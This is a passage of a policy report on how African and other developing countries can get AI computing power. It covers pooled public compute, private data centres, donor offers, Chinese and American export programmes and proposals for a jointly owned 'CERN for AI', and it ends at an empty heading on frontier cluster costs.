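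The five-year purchase could give India computing time to lend to other countries. Under the earlier terms, unused hours belonged to the suppliers, so the government had none to lend. If it buys time on 10,000 GPUs in advance, it will hold about 61 million GPU-hours a year at 70% utilisation, and any hours that Indians don't use will be lost. About 4% of that total would cover Gitau's estimate of what all of Africa needs, if the chips were of a suitable type. India has not offered to lend any of this time.

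## Plans to pool computing power in Africa

African governments have plans that don't depend on spare computing time from India or Europe. Since 2025 they, along with companies and donors, have announced tens of billions of dollars for AI on the continent, partly for computers that several countries would share. Most of that money still has no named source. Cassava Technologies, a private company, seems to have far more AI chips than all the public computers on record in Africa combined.

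### What the Africa Compute Tracker found

The Africa Compute Tracker is an online map of machines that could be useful for AI. In *Take the Train*, Manouan, Anagbah and colleagues (2025) describe building it from manufacturers' reports, academic papers, government records and industry partnerships. They included only systems faster than 0.2 petaFLOPS, or 2 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. A single H100 GPU reaches five times that speed in sixteen-bit arithmetic, but a higher threshold would have excluded much of Africa's hardware.

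The map leaves out planned machines and chips from makers other than Nvidia. Many private and government systems also have no public documentation, so the tracker includes a form for reporting missing ones. Manouan and colleagues put the number of supercomputers in Africa at up to 35, in 11 countries, but most of that capacity uses ordinary processors for work such as weather forecasting. They list five notable systems, all of which had GPUs by September 2025:

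| Country | System | GPUs | Rough equivalent in H100s, by sixteen-bit speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morocco | Toubkal | 12 H100, about 20 A100 | 18 |
| Senegal | Taouey | 48 V100 | 6 |
| South Africa | Lengau | 36 V100 | 4.5 |
| Tunisia | Nvidia DGX server | 8 A100 | 2.5 |
| Côte d'Ivoire | Unnamed | 24 K80 | Less than 1 |

Together they equal about 32 H100s, or four Nvidia servers. At 70% utilisation, that comes to 196,000 GPU-hours a year, the same order of magnitude as Shikoh Gitau's figure of 125,000 for the whole continent.

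Estimates that include private machines are higher and much less certain. The Guardian Nigeria's *African infrastructure boom fails to close global ‘compute’ gap* puts Africa's share of the world's AI compute at roughly 0.2%. That share of the mid-2026 world total would be almost 90,000 H100-equivalents. Either the estimate is too high or cloud companies have a great many chips in Africa that no public list includes.

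### Why renting abroad is difficult

African researchers could in principle rent chips from a foreign cloud company instead. Most such companies ask for an international bank card, and in 2021 only 4.2% of people in sub-Saharan Africa had a credit card. Many people there use mobile money, which lets them pay by phone without a bank account, but few cloud platforms accept it.

The platforms also charge in dollars. If the local currency lost a third of its value against the dollar, a Nigerian or Ghanaian team's cloud bill would rise by half in that currency while its grant stayed the same.

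Distance slows African users' connections to major cloud services. A round trip to an Amazon or Microsoft cloud region typically takes 74 to 84 milliseconds from Africa, compared with 12 to 15 in Europe and North America, though this delay hardly matters for fine-tuning. Building data centres in Africa would avoid the delay, but power supply is an obstacle, since fewer than half of Africans have reliable electricity from the grid. Some countries also require data to stay within their borders, which can rule out both foreign cloud regions and shared data centres elsewhere in Africa.

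Manouan and colleagues also repeat a popular claim that only 5% of Africa's AI talent has enough compute. The claim is based on the habits of up to 11,000 data scientists on Zindi, a platform for AI competitions. The other 95% use Google's Colab, which offers a few free hours a week on older chips. This is good evidence that beginners and students lack compute, but it doesn't show how much they would use if they had more.

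### The Kigali declaration and its $60 billion fund

In April 2025, 52 of Africa's 54 states signed the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence in Kigali, as did the African Union and Smart Africa, an alliance that promotes digital policy across the continent. The Democratic Republic of Congo and Tanzania are not listed as signatories. In the declaration (AI Expo Africa, *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence*, 2025), governments promise "distributed sovereign compute infrastructure" in every region and affordable computing for universities, research centres and start-ups. A high-speed network would connect regional data centres.

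The compute pledges don't specify a number of chips, a host country or a date. They also leave open whether "sovereign" machines would belong to each state or to a region, which is the main question partners in a pool have to settle. CIO Africa's *Africa’s AI Declaration Is A Good Start* called the declaration bold and comprehensive, but "very, very fluffy in parts".

The declaration's proposed $60 billion Africa AI Fund would combine public, private and philanthropic money. *Financing Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Hung, Adan and colleagues, 2026) identified 46 publicly announced AI infrastructure projects in Africa between 2019 and 2025, worth $12.7 billion in total, or about a fifth of the fund's proposed size.

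Nine months after the signing, it remained "largely on paper", with no binding funding formula or public timetable, according to News Ghana's *Africa's US$60 Billion AI Dream Confronts Governance Reality* (2026). The council meant to oversee it still had no clear structure. Governments also have little to contribute. African public debt averaged 66% of GDP in 2024, and more than 20 countries were in debt distress or at high risk of it.

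Smart Africa and the Digital Impact Alliance launched an AI Leaders Collective on 1 December 2026 to turn Africa's AI priorities into results, according to Africapreneurs' *Smart Africa and DIAL Launch the AI Leaders Collective* (2026).

Manouan and colleagues calculate that an African version of EuroHPC would take $10 billion, or about 17% of the $60 billion fund. They base this figure on the European budget rather than on African demand. The chips that could meet Gitau's estimate would cost $14 million, or 0.02% of the fund, so a modest pool could start before the full $60 billion is available.

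In February 2026 the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) began designing an "AI 10 Billion" initiative, which would seek up to $10 billion by 2035 for start-ups, data infrastructure and policy support. As of October, they planned to begin with five countries and were still inviting governments, investors and charities to join, according to UNDP (2026). The number of jobs they expected had fallen from as many as 45 million to 25 million.

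In November the bank's former president, Akinwumi Adesina, proposed a separate $10 billion fund to anchor a wider $50 billion effort (Whitehead, 2026, *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund to Put Africa at the Front*). Adding these totals would probably count the same donors and investors several times.

*Financing the AI Triad* (2026), whose stages resemble the UN's readiness tiers, argues that a country's first public computing facilities need funding that doesn't require a quick return, such as sovereign loans and grants. Private investors in a mixed fund would be more likely to choose data centres with paying customers.

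### Cassava's AI factories

Cassava, founded by the Zimbabwean businessman Strive Masiyiwa, is building private data centres called "AI factories", which are unrelated to EuroHPC's programme of the same name. It plans to install up to 12,000 Nvidia GPUs in South Africa, Egypt, Nigeria, Kenya and Morocco, at a cost of about $720 million. According to NTU (2025), the South African site was originally due to open by June 2025, followed by sites in the other four countries.

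Intelligent CIO Africa reports that 3,000 GPUs reached the South African site and that a further 12,000 would follow over three to four years. Other accounts treat 12,000 as the total. Cassava said in late 2025 that all 12,000 were "now being deployed" at five sites, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Cassava Technologies Unveils Major AI Factory Plans with 12,000 Nvidia GPUs*. Chips that are being deployed may not be installed yet, so 3,000 is the safer figure.

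Even 3,000 chips would supply 18.4 million GPU-hours a year if they match the H100 and run at 70% utilisation. That is over 90 times as much as the five public machines supply and seven times Gitau's estimate of demand. African researchers may then be held back less by a shortage of chips on the continent than by a lack of money to rent them.

Cassava sells its computing time as a service, so its costs give an idea of the price it needs. The planned spending comes to $60,000 per GPU. Recovering that over five years at 70% utilisation takes:

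$60,000 ÷ (5 × 8,760 × 0.7) = $1.96 per GPU-hour

Electricity, staff and interest would add to the hardware cost, so Cassava would struggle to undercut the $2.50 an hour assumed earlier. If customers used only 35% of the available hours, the hardware alone would cost $3.91 per hour used. A local supplier could still make renting easier by accepting local currency or mobile money. ST Digital, a smaller African cloud company, already takes mobile money.

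Cassava's machines provide public compute only if somebody buys hours for public users. The Rockefeller Foundation took a step towards this in November 2025 with a deal that gives grantees working in eight African countries access to the machines (Rockefeller Foundation, 2025). Governments could also subsidize hours, following India's model. A 40% subsidy on a million hours at $2.50 an hour would cost them $1 million.

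Other private projects are harder to assess. Partners in South Africa announced an AI cloud with 400 Nvidia B300 chips and a speed of 7.2 exaflops. tech.africa's *400 NVIDIA GPUs to power a South African AI cloud* notes that they did not give an opening date or the numerical precision used for that speed. The figure equals 144 petaFLOPS per server, the top of the range that Manouan and colleagues give for this model, so the partners probably used the least precise arithmetic, which gives the highest speed. In Uganda, the Aeonian Project plans a 100-megawatt site inside a hydropower station, with its first phase due in the second half of 2026.

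### Hours from Italy

Italy made the most specific donor offer. At a forum in Nairobi in February 2026, UNDP and Italy's Cineca supercomputing centre announced 1.5 million GPU-hours for 130 African innovators, and cloud credits from Amazon and Microsoft. The offer runs through the AI Hub for Sustainable Development, which Italy and UNDP set up with G7 backing. It is aimed mainly at start-ups and other private companies, unlike ICAIN's African pilots.

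An equal split would give each innovator about 11,500 hours, enough for about 40 of the earlier fine-tuning jobs. The total is 60% of Gitau's estimate of a year's demand. However, UNDP's *Nairobi AI Forum 2026 Drives AI Adoption and Impact* (2026) does not specify the chip or the period. Cineca hosts Leonardo, one of the older EuroHPC machines, whose A100-class chips have about a third of an H100's sixteen-bit speed. If the hours are on Leonardo, the total is equivalent to about 500,000 H100 hours.

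According to *Seven African-European AI Partnerships Signed in Bologna* (Whitehead, 2026), in June the hub also brought about seven partnerships between African innovators and European companies, signed in Bologna.

UNDP also leads the Africa Green Compute Coalition, which wants a common system of governance and finance for African compute. The coalition sees an immediate opportunity to invest $150 million and demand for 7 million GPU-hours to train models. The World Economic Forum (2025) spreads the same 7 million over three years, or 2.3 million a year, which is close to Gitau's figure. If the $150 million served only that demand, each GPU-hour would cost about $21. Renting all 7 million at $2.50 an hour would cost $17.5 million. The $150 million makes sense only if the coalition expects many other customers or if the investment includes power and buildings that will last for decades.

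### Nigeria's proposal

Nigeria made the clearest proposal for governments to share machines. At a conference on shared African compute in Abuja on 21–22 October 2026, the head of its national centre for AI and robotics, speaking for the communications minister, suggested linking the country's GPUs with those of Rwanda, Senegal and Kenya. According to Camara, in *Infrastructures IA*, the four countries could then develop large language models that none of them could run alone. Whitehead (2026), in *Nigeria Proposes Pooling Africa’s Compute for Large-Scale AI Work*, describes a broader aim of helping researchers across the continent.

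The public machines are still far too small for this. Of the five systems in the tracker, only Senegal's Taouey is in one of the four countries. It supplies the equivalent of about 37,000 H100-hours a year, so it would take about 120 years to train the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example. The pool would need roughly 2,000 H100s running continuously to finish in three months.

More chips are arriving in Nigeria, but they belong to companies. Techpoint Africa reports that Airtel has received its first GPUs for a 38-megawatt data centre in Lagos, and that MTN is adding GPUs to another data centre. The state has a stronger position at Kasi Cloud because Nigeria's sovereign wealth fund backs the company's Lagos campus. A pool could include these machines only if a government bought time on them or required the owners to set some aside.

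More chips wouldn't be enough, because the connections between countries are slow. Sending a full set of updates for the 70-billion-parameter model over a 10-gigabit-per-second link takes almost two minutes, while chips in one cluster exchange updates every few seconds. Exchanging updates only every few hundred steps could make the delay tolerable. But under a common training method, each site would still need about 1.1 terabytes of chip memory for its own copy of the model and training data structures, which requires 14 H100s for memory alone.

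*Build Africa's Shared Compute & AI Infrastructure* (Build Conference, 2026) lists "severe shortfalls" in power, connectivity, skilled people and network bandwidth.

A pool that sends each job to one suitable machine is much more realistic. Its first user might be a project that Nigeria, Kenya, Benin, Namibia and Togo launched with the mobile industry association GSMA in July 2026. The project aims to build AI models based on Nigeria's earlier work on a language model (Whitehead (2026), in *GSMA and Five African Governments Launch ATLAS Umoja AI*). Nigeria and one other of the pool's four proposed partners are therefore already cooperating on models.

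| Plan | Announced | Named source | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa AI Fund | $60 billion | None settled by January 2026 | None from the fund by January 2026 |
| AI 10 Billion | Up to $10 billion | Two organisers, still inviting funders in October 2026 | None announced |
| Cassava | About $720 million, up to 12,000 GPUs | Cassava, which sells the time | 3,000 GPUs reported delivered |
| AI Hub and Cineca | 1.5 million GPU-hours | Cineca, with Italy and UNDP | Existing machines in Italy |
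| Nigeria's proposal | A link between four countries' GPUs | Each country's own machines | Taouey in Senegal is the only one in the tracker's list |

### What a pool would need

A university in Ghana that wants 5,000 GPU-hours to adapt a speech model should be able to apply once, in English or French, to a single panel that decides on behalf of all members. Otherwise it would face four sets of forms and deadlines, and would probably keep using Colab. The pool also needs one login system and a help desk whose staff know all the machines.

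The network is fast enough for many such jobs. A terabyte of recordings takes about 22 hours to send at 100 megabits a second, which is slow but acceptable for a project that lasts months. Reliability is a bigger worry. Almost half of the internet traffic between African countries passes through exchange points outside the continent, so a fault in Europe could cut off a user in Accra from a machine in Nairobi.

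Data rules may be the hardest part of pooling computing power. AlgeriaTech counts 44 African countries with data protection frameworks, but data cannot necessarily be sent between two countries just because both have such laws. The African Union encourages cross-border flows, yet its convention on cybersecurity and personal data took almost ten years to get the 15 ratifications it needed and came into force only in 2023. Many governments treat data as a matter of national sovereignty. Senegal and Nigeria, both in the proposed pool, are among the countries whose differing rules complicate a common approach.

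The four states could start with data that raises few objections, such as published text, satellite images and weather records. Patient files could stay in their home country if hospitals used federated learning. Another option is a "data embassy", a facility abroad where the sending country's law still applies. AI 10 Billion includes regional data embassies in its plans.

Members also need a fair way to count what each contributes. If Senegal contributed its 48 V100s and a partner contributed 64 H100s, both in use 70% of the time, counting raw GPU-hours would credit Senegal with 43% of the pool. Adjusting for chip speed would credit it with 9%. Adjusting is fairer, but it would disappoint owners of old machines, and the pool would have to update the conversion rates as new chips arrive. Countries without machines could pay in cash, and a share of hours could be reserved for those that can't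 pay.

### One regional centre or many national machines

TechCabal's *Africa can't build 54 clouds, and importing one won't fix it* (2026) argues for regional building in its title. The costs in *Take the Train* allow a rough test of that argument for research computing. An eight-chip H100 server costs $300,000–500,000 to buy. Each year, power and cooling add $10,000–30,000, support adds up to $50,000, and technical staff add $120,000–200,000.

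The table compares one server in each of 54 countries with the same 432 chips in one place, using the middle of each range. At an assumed 70% utilisation over three years, either arrangement provides 7.9 million GPU-hours. The table also assumes that the single centre needs five times as many staff as one server, and it leaves out buildings.

| | 54 national servers | One regional centre | Renting at $2.50 |
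|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | $21.6 million | $21.6 million | – |
| Power and support | $7.3 million | $7.3 million | – |
| Staff | $25.9 million | $2.4 million | – |
| Total | $54.8 million | $31.3 million | $19.9 million |
| Cost per GPU-hour | $6.90 | $3.94 | $2.50 |

Nearly all of the centre's cost advantage comes from staffing, and the assumed salaries look high for most African countries. If salaries were a quarter as high, national servers would cost $4.45 an hour and the centre $3.71. Higher utilisation would then be a better argument for sharing than savings on staff. A small country might use its server a third of the time, while a centre with users in 54 countries could keep its servers busy nearly all the time. At half the assumed utilisation, national servers would cost almost $9 an hour even with the lower salaries.

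Small machines can handle fine-tuning. A job of 290 GPU-hours takes a day and a half on one eight-chip server. The regional centre could run many such jobs at once, but it would need 14 months to train the 70-billion-parameter model. So it would not make a new class of very large models possible, at least at this size.

National servers also keep sensitive data within the country and give local engineers a machine to learn on. Each needs less than 20 kilowatts even in a hot climate, which a university could supply with solar panels, batteries and a generator. The centre would need about a megawatt, day and night. Manouan and colleagues suggest Kenya, Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa as possible sites for AI hubs with clean power.

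The four states in Nigeria's proposal have no shared court like the EU's Court of Justice to turn to if a host later shut the others out. Nigeria and Senegal belong to one regional community and Kenya and Rwanda to another, each with its own court, so a treaty among the four would have to provide for arbitration. Disputes would be easier to settle if states first shared computing power within one regional community, which Manouan and colleagues consider the minimum for a joint undertaking.

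They recommend renting for immediate needs, adding modular data centres over one to three years, and aiming for joint ownership in the long run. The costs above support starting with rented time. Even without owning chips, a pool could negotiate bulk discounts, as Shaun Seow suggested in New Delhi, and let universities pay in naira, shillings or francs. Its members would also learn how much computing power their researchers use before deciding whether to build.

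## Infrastructure offered by China and by the United States

Governments without much compute can also turn to the two countries that have most of it. China founded an international AI organisation in July 2026, and has so far mainly offered training places and free large models, which its companies publish for anyone to download. The United States has mainly offered to sell packages of American chips, cloud services and models, and it uses export licences to decide who may buy the chips.

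### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, a year after the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed it. The agreement creates an independent intergovernmental body, based in Shanghai, to promote cooperation on AI and its global governance, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. WAICO follows the purposes of the UN Charter but is not part of the UN. Guterres attended the signing and appealed for his own fund in Shanghai the next day.

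The founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Indonesia, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Cameroon are among the Asian and African founders. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* that nine more countries had joined by mid-August, bringing the total to 38.

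The ministry's summary of the agreement mentions no budget, membership fee or provision on compute. What WAICO can become will depend largely on who funds it. If members paid by a fixed formula, it could buy machines and divide the computing time, as EuroHPC does. If China paid for nearly everything, the other members would probably have little say over who got computing time. Few of the other founders have much compute, so a WAICO pool would in any case depend heavily on Chinese machines.

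The clearest promise so far is President Xi Jinping's pledge of 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years, reported in China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). If the 37 members other than China shared the places equally, each could send 27 people a year. That is enough to staff a small national computing centre, and many such centres lack trained staff. But the pledge doesn't include any machines for the trainees to use when they return.

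### What China had offered before

WAICO follows several years of Chinese promises on AI capacity. In October 2023 China launched a Global AI Governance Initiative, in which it asked states to respect other countries' sovereignty when supplying AI abroad. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity, with more than 140 co-sponsors. In an action plan a year later, China called for faster construction of data centres and computing power around the world. None of these texts committed China to supplying a specific number of chips or GPU-hours.

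Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are a more tangible contribution. Downloading a trained model the size of the earlier 70-billion-parameter example saves a training run of 4.4 million GPU-hours, or about $11 million at $2.50 an hour. The largest models are still expensive to run. One copy of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, needs 18 H100s, which would cost $612,000 at their release price. European researchers can already use the model through EGI's shared copy, a public service that China doesn't run.

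The Chinese companies Huawei and Alibaba also sell computing time abroad, through cloud data centres in Thailand and other countries. These services widen the choice of supplier, but they are commercial services like Amazon's, not public compute. China may have few advanced chips to spare for foreign aid, because its own companies struggle to get enough of them.

### China's proposed export controls

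On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas, but not using them through a website, an app or a programming interface. It would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and simplify licensing for open-source exports. China's commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

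The draft therefore would not affect a university that has already downloaded Kimi K3, or a start-up that sends questions to a model in China. It could affect a health ministry that wants a Chinese company to install an unpublished model on the ministry's own servers. Governments that want to keep sensitive data at home would choose this arrangement, and they might need Beijing's permission for it. Even before the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, as ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains.

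### The American export programme

President Donald Trump ordered the American programme in Executive Order 14320, which covers exports of the American AI "technology stack", meaning everything from chips to finished applications. The Commerce Department runs the programme. Groups of companies could apply between April and June 2026 to have their AI packages promoted abroad.

The rules are in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). A package must cover five layers:

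- chips, servers, cloud services and other hardware or infrastructure
- data pipelines and labelling
- AI models
- security
- applications for particular uses, such as farming or health care

An American company must lead each group. American content should make up at least 51% of the value of the hardware layer, which is hard to achieve when most advanced chips come from Taiwan. The department can make exceptions. Companies from a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China, can't be members, subcontractors or local partners, and neither can companies they control. This could exclude a local telecoms operator with a Chinese majority shareholder. A package also can't include Chinese open-weight models, though a buyer that owns its servers could presumably install one later.

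Foreign companies can join. In exceptional cases, one may supply the largest part of the hardware or the models, but only in a package for its home country. A Kenyan cloud company, for example, could be the main hardware supplier in a package for Kenya but not in one for Rwanda. The exception is therefore of little use to countries that want to build a regional pool around one of their own companies.

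The department received 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026). The department named the first 33 successful groups on 16 November, roughly two months later than its planned review times implied. By then the programme had been renamed the American SI Exports Program, because the Trump administration now calls AI "super intelligence".

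American diplomats will offer the packages to foreign buyers from a "menu". One package comes from the software company Salesforce. Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, reports that it runs on Salesforce's own cloud architecture, on American infrastructure, and supplies AI agents through the company's existing platform. Cloud services count towards the hardware layer, so a government could buy a complete package without getting its own data centre or chips.

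A second phase opened for applications on 30 November. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's website for the programme, companies can now form a group in response to a specific deal and need to cover only the layers that deal requires. This should suit a country that wants only a cluster on which to run models it chooses.

### Who would pay for and own the data centres

The programme has no standard ownership arrangement, so each group must explain who will build, own, operate and support what it sells. A government might buy a cluster outright, a local company might own the building and rent out the chips, or an American cloud company might own everything. Under OpenAI's plan for Abu Dhabi, announced in May 2025 before the programme existed, the Emirati company G42 builds the data centre and OpenAI and Oracle operate it.

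The buyer pays, but American agencies may help with loans, guarantees, insurance or equity. Designated packages get priority when the Commerce Department refers companies to those agencies, but designation doesn't guarantee financing or even an export licence.

Cheaper credit would help less than it might seem. Suppose a country builds a 1,000-chip site at $60,000 per chip, the cost that Cassava planned for, and an American agency lends it 85% of the $60 million for five years. The table shows what the country's deposit and repayments would come to per GPU-hour, before electricity and staff:

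| Interest rate | At 70% utilisation | At 50% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | $2.27 | $3.18 |
| 9% | $2.43 | $3.40 |

Cutting the interest rate by three percentage points lowers the hourly cost by 16 cents at 70% utilisation, while letting utilisation fall to 50% raises it by about 90 cents. A government considering a loan should probably put more effort into finding users than into negotiating the rate.

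The poorest countries are unlikely to be the programme's first customers. The call for proposals favours markets with proven demand where American support could decide whether buyers choose American technology or technology from a country of concern. A country with few AI users and no Chinese bidder meets neither condition. The second condition may also give a government that wants American attention a reason to ask for a Chinese offer first.

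Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn against using the programme to approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. This is a real risk when the programme mainly offers introductions and faster paperwork, which a rich buyer can usually do without. A loan to a country that commercial lenders avoid would make more difference.

### Pax Silica and the San Francisco declaration

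The State Department leads a separate effort, Pax Silica, which began in December 2025. Its members want to secure the supply chains behind AI, from critical minerals and chip factories to energy and shipping. The founding *Pax Silica Declaration* calls a reliable supply chain "indispensable to our mutual economic security". By summer 2026 the group included 24 countries, the EU and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. At its June summit, 35 economies signed a broader statement on AI opportunities.

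On 15 November, the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) reports that they agreed to protect sensitive technology (including software, materials and manufacturing knowledge) and critical infrastructure (such as ports, energy networks and communications). They also proposed five working groups, including one on using AI across the economy and another on secure hubs for supply chains.

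The declaration aims to protect the supply of chips, but it doesn't promise any member a share of them. It imposes no tariffs, trade bans or treaty obligations, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). A country could benefit indirectly if the group prevented a shortage, but it would still have to buy its own compute.

The group has little confirmed money. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million of foreign assistance into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. A further $50 million could go to checking cargo electronically, starting in Panama. Neither sum is for computing time. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) found no public record that the department had spent any of the fund, and could not confirm a recipient for the cargo project as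 of 17 November.

Maxwell (2026) reports in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* that tens of thousands of people in the Philippines protested against a planned Pax Silica hub about the size of 3,000 football fields. The initiative's plans for the country include AI data centres. The host country mainly contributes land and electricity to such a site, so people who live nearby may bear much of the burden even if foreign investors pay for all the chips.

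### How chip licences limit what countries can build and share

American export law applies to Nvidia's chips even though TSMC makes them in Taiwan, because it also covers foreign products made with certain American technology. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the chip, the destination, the buyer and the intended use. Moving a chip to another country later can also require permission. So when a group of countries buys a cluster together, the choice of host matters to Washington as well as to the partners, who may not be free to move the machines if the host breaks its commitments.

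Licences can also set conditions on who uses the machines. If a regional centre in Africa wanted to admit researchers from every country on the continent, but its licence excluded some users or institutions, it would have to screen applicants by American rules as well as its own. Partners would benefit from agreeing on who will be eligible before they order the chips.

US rules on chip exports can change in less time than it takes to build a data centre. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that would have limited most countries to about 50,000 advanced chips each through 2027, unless the owner obtained special authorisation. The Trump administration dropped it in May, days before companies had to comply. The limit would have applied to Poland and Portugal, which both want an AI gigafactory, and a finished medium-scale gigafactory needs at least 75,000 H100-equivalents.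 The United States could therefore have blocked one of Europe's largest shared projects by refusing authorisation, without any decision by the EU.

In July 2026 the United States relaxed its chip restrictions on the United Arab Emirates after Emirati support in the Iran conflict, according to a headline in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. But in November the Commerce Department moved to close a loophole in its chip controls through an interim final rule, according to Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*. Agencies can usually put such rules into force without first asking for public comments.

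American law can still apply to buyers of Chinese chips. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips risked breaking its export rules, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology and without the required permission. That month a Malaysian deputy minister announced a plan to install 3,000 Ascend chips, but her office withdrew the statement a day later without explanation. The chips may also be less suitable for a shared machine, since users would have to adapt software written for Nvidia chips.

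### Cost, control, data and withdrawal

A country can combine Chinese and American offers. The terms depend more on whether it rents a service or owns the machines than on which government it deals with.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Open models are free to download; cloud services are commercial | Buyers pay, possibly with help from American lenders |
| Control of the machine | The user's, for an open model on its own servers; the company's, in a Chinese cloud | Agreed package by package |
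| Location of data | On the user's servers or in a Chinese company's cloud | On local servers or in an American company's cloud |
| Power to withdraw | Future models and support, but not copies already downloaded | Cloud access, support and new chips, but not chips already installed |

A cloud provider's home government may be able to obtain data on the provider's servers even when they are in another country. A 2018 American law lets courts order American companies to hand over data they control, wherever they keep it. Chinese law requires companies and citizens to support the state's intelligence work. Patient files are safer if a hospital runs an open model on its own servers, maintained by local staff. This costs more per GPU-hour if the servers are often idle, but the chip supplier has no routine reason to see the data.

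Suppliers have the most power to cut off a country when they provide cloud services. If the US or Chinese government ordered a company to stop serving a country, users could lose access the same day. A country that owned its cluster could keep using it, but would gradually fall behind without replacement chips. Older chips can still fine-tune models or run smaller ones, so owning the machines gives a government time to find another supplier.

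Downloaded models are the hardest thing to take back. A country that has downloaded Kimi K3 can keep running it for as long as it has the chips, whatever China decides about the next version. A Chinese model on American chips is therefore a fairly robust combination, although neither government designed its offer with that combination in mind. The country would still depend on the United States for its next cluster and on Moonshot or another developer for its next model.

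### Each government's case, and its rival's reply

China says it wants to spread the benefits of AI more widely. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) described WAICO as a response to the global South's call to "bridge the digital and intelligent divide". At the founding conference, Xi argued that AI should be "a symphony of international cooperation" and that no country should monopolise it. China also appeals to governments that dislike conditions imposed from abroad. In a position paper submitted to a UN meeting in July 2026, it said countries should respect each other's "digital sovereignty" and choose their own paths in developing technology.

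The American government's main argument is about trust. When the Commerce Department announced the programme, William Kimmitt, its under secretary for international trade, promised "secure, scalable AI systems to trusted partners". He also wanted the world's next AI infrastructure to run on American technology, standards and values, and to support well-paid American jobs. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who leads Pax Silica, told the Hudson Institute that American-led systems should become "the global default".

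Helberg accuses America's opponents of using supply chains for political coercion and of using dependency "as a leash". The call for proposals likewise aims to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's "adversaries". The concern is reasonable, since a supplier of essential technology can use it to apply pressure. But it applies even more strongly to American chips, because few countries can get comparable hardware elsewhere. The relaxed rules for the Emirates suggest that Washington, too, uses access to reward political support.

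Beijing complains that the United States is dividing the world into blocs. *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation*, published in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily after the San Francisco declaration, argues that shutting China out would raise costs and slow development. *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* reports the official Chinese view that American chip controls are an attempt to preserve technological hegemony. The point about cost is plausible, because a buyer with one permitted supplier has little bargaining power. China's claim to be the open alternative holds best for models it has already released. One official told China Daily that the country had "firmly rejected closed and exclusive development models", but the October draft would let Beijing decide which unpublished models could leave the country.

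Many governments don't want to choose between the United States and China. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists Kazakhstan among the members of Pax Silica in June 2026, and Kazakhstan's deputy prime minister signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. Stanciuc reports that by August, Washington was drafting a letter telling 35 countries that they could not belong to both camps. If Washington enforced that, a country could put its supply of American chips at risk by joining WAICO, which so far has mostly training places to offer. This is one reason some researchers want middle powers, countries with real technical and financial means but far less compute than the United States or China, to build a large machine of their own.

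## Proposals for a jointly owned frontier-scale computing centre

People who want several countries to build one very large AI computing centre together often call it a "CERN for AI", after the physics laboratory near Geneva. The name covers plans that have little in common, including a public laboratory for European scientists, an American-led project modelled on a fighter jet programme, and a company that middle powers would own because they can't rely on American AI. By early December 2026, no group of governments had agreed to build a centre of this size.

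### How CERN works, and how far AI could copy it

CERN, which about 25 states own, runs particle accelerators that no European country could easily pay for alone. Its founding convention, signed in 1953, gives each member state one vote on the governing council, which decides most questions by simple majority and the budget by a two-thirds majority. Members contribute in proportion to national income, with each member's share capped at a quarter of the total, and together they pay roughly $1.5 billion a year. The convention bars CERN from military work and requires it to make its results generally available.

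The payment formula would transfer easily to AI. Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that the reason for sharing would too, because large clusters have become too expensive for universities, much as accelerators did. Belfield also likes that CERN grew in stages, with a separate decision on each new accelerator. Members of an AI centre could likewise order a second cluster only if the first had been worth the money.

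Other features of CERN would not carry over to an AI centre. CERN's largest accelerator was still the most powerful in the world more than fifteen years after it started up in 2008, whereas Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy assume in their financial model that data centres replace AI chips every four years. CERN designs much of its own equipment, but an AI centre would have to buy chips from a few companies, subject to American export law. An AI centre would also compete with companies, which CERN did not have to do in its search for the Higgs boson.

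Openness is the hardest feature of CERN to copy, because publishing a frontier model's parameters would make the model available to criminals and hostile states as well, whereas physics results are difficult to misuse. CERN and the International Space Station both brought rival powers together, but Belfield thinks a joint AI project between the United States and China is neither feasible nor desirable, because frontier AI has military uses and spies would want to steal it.

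### What a frontier cluster costs

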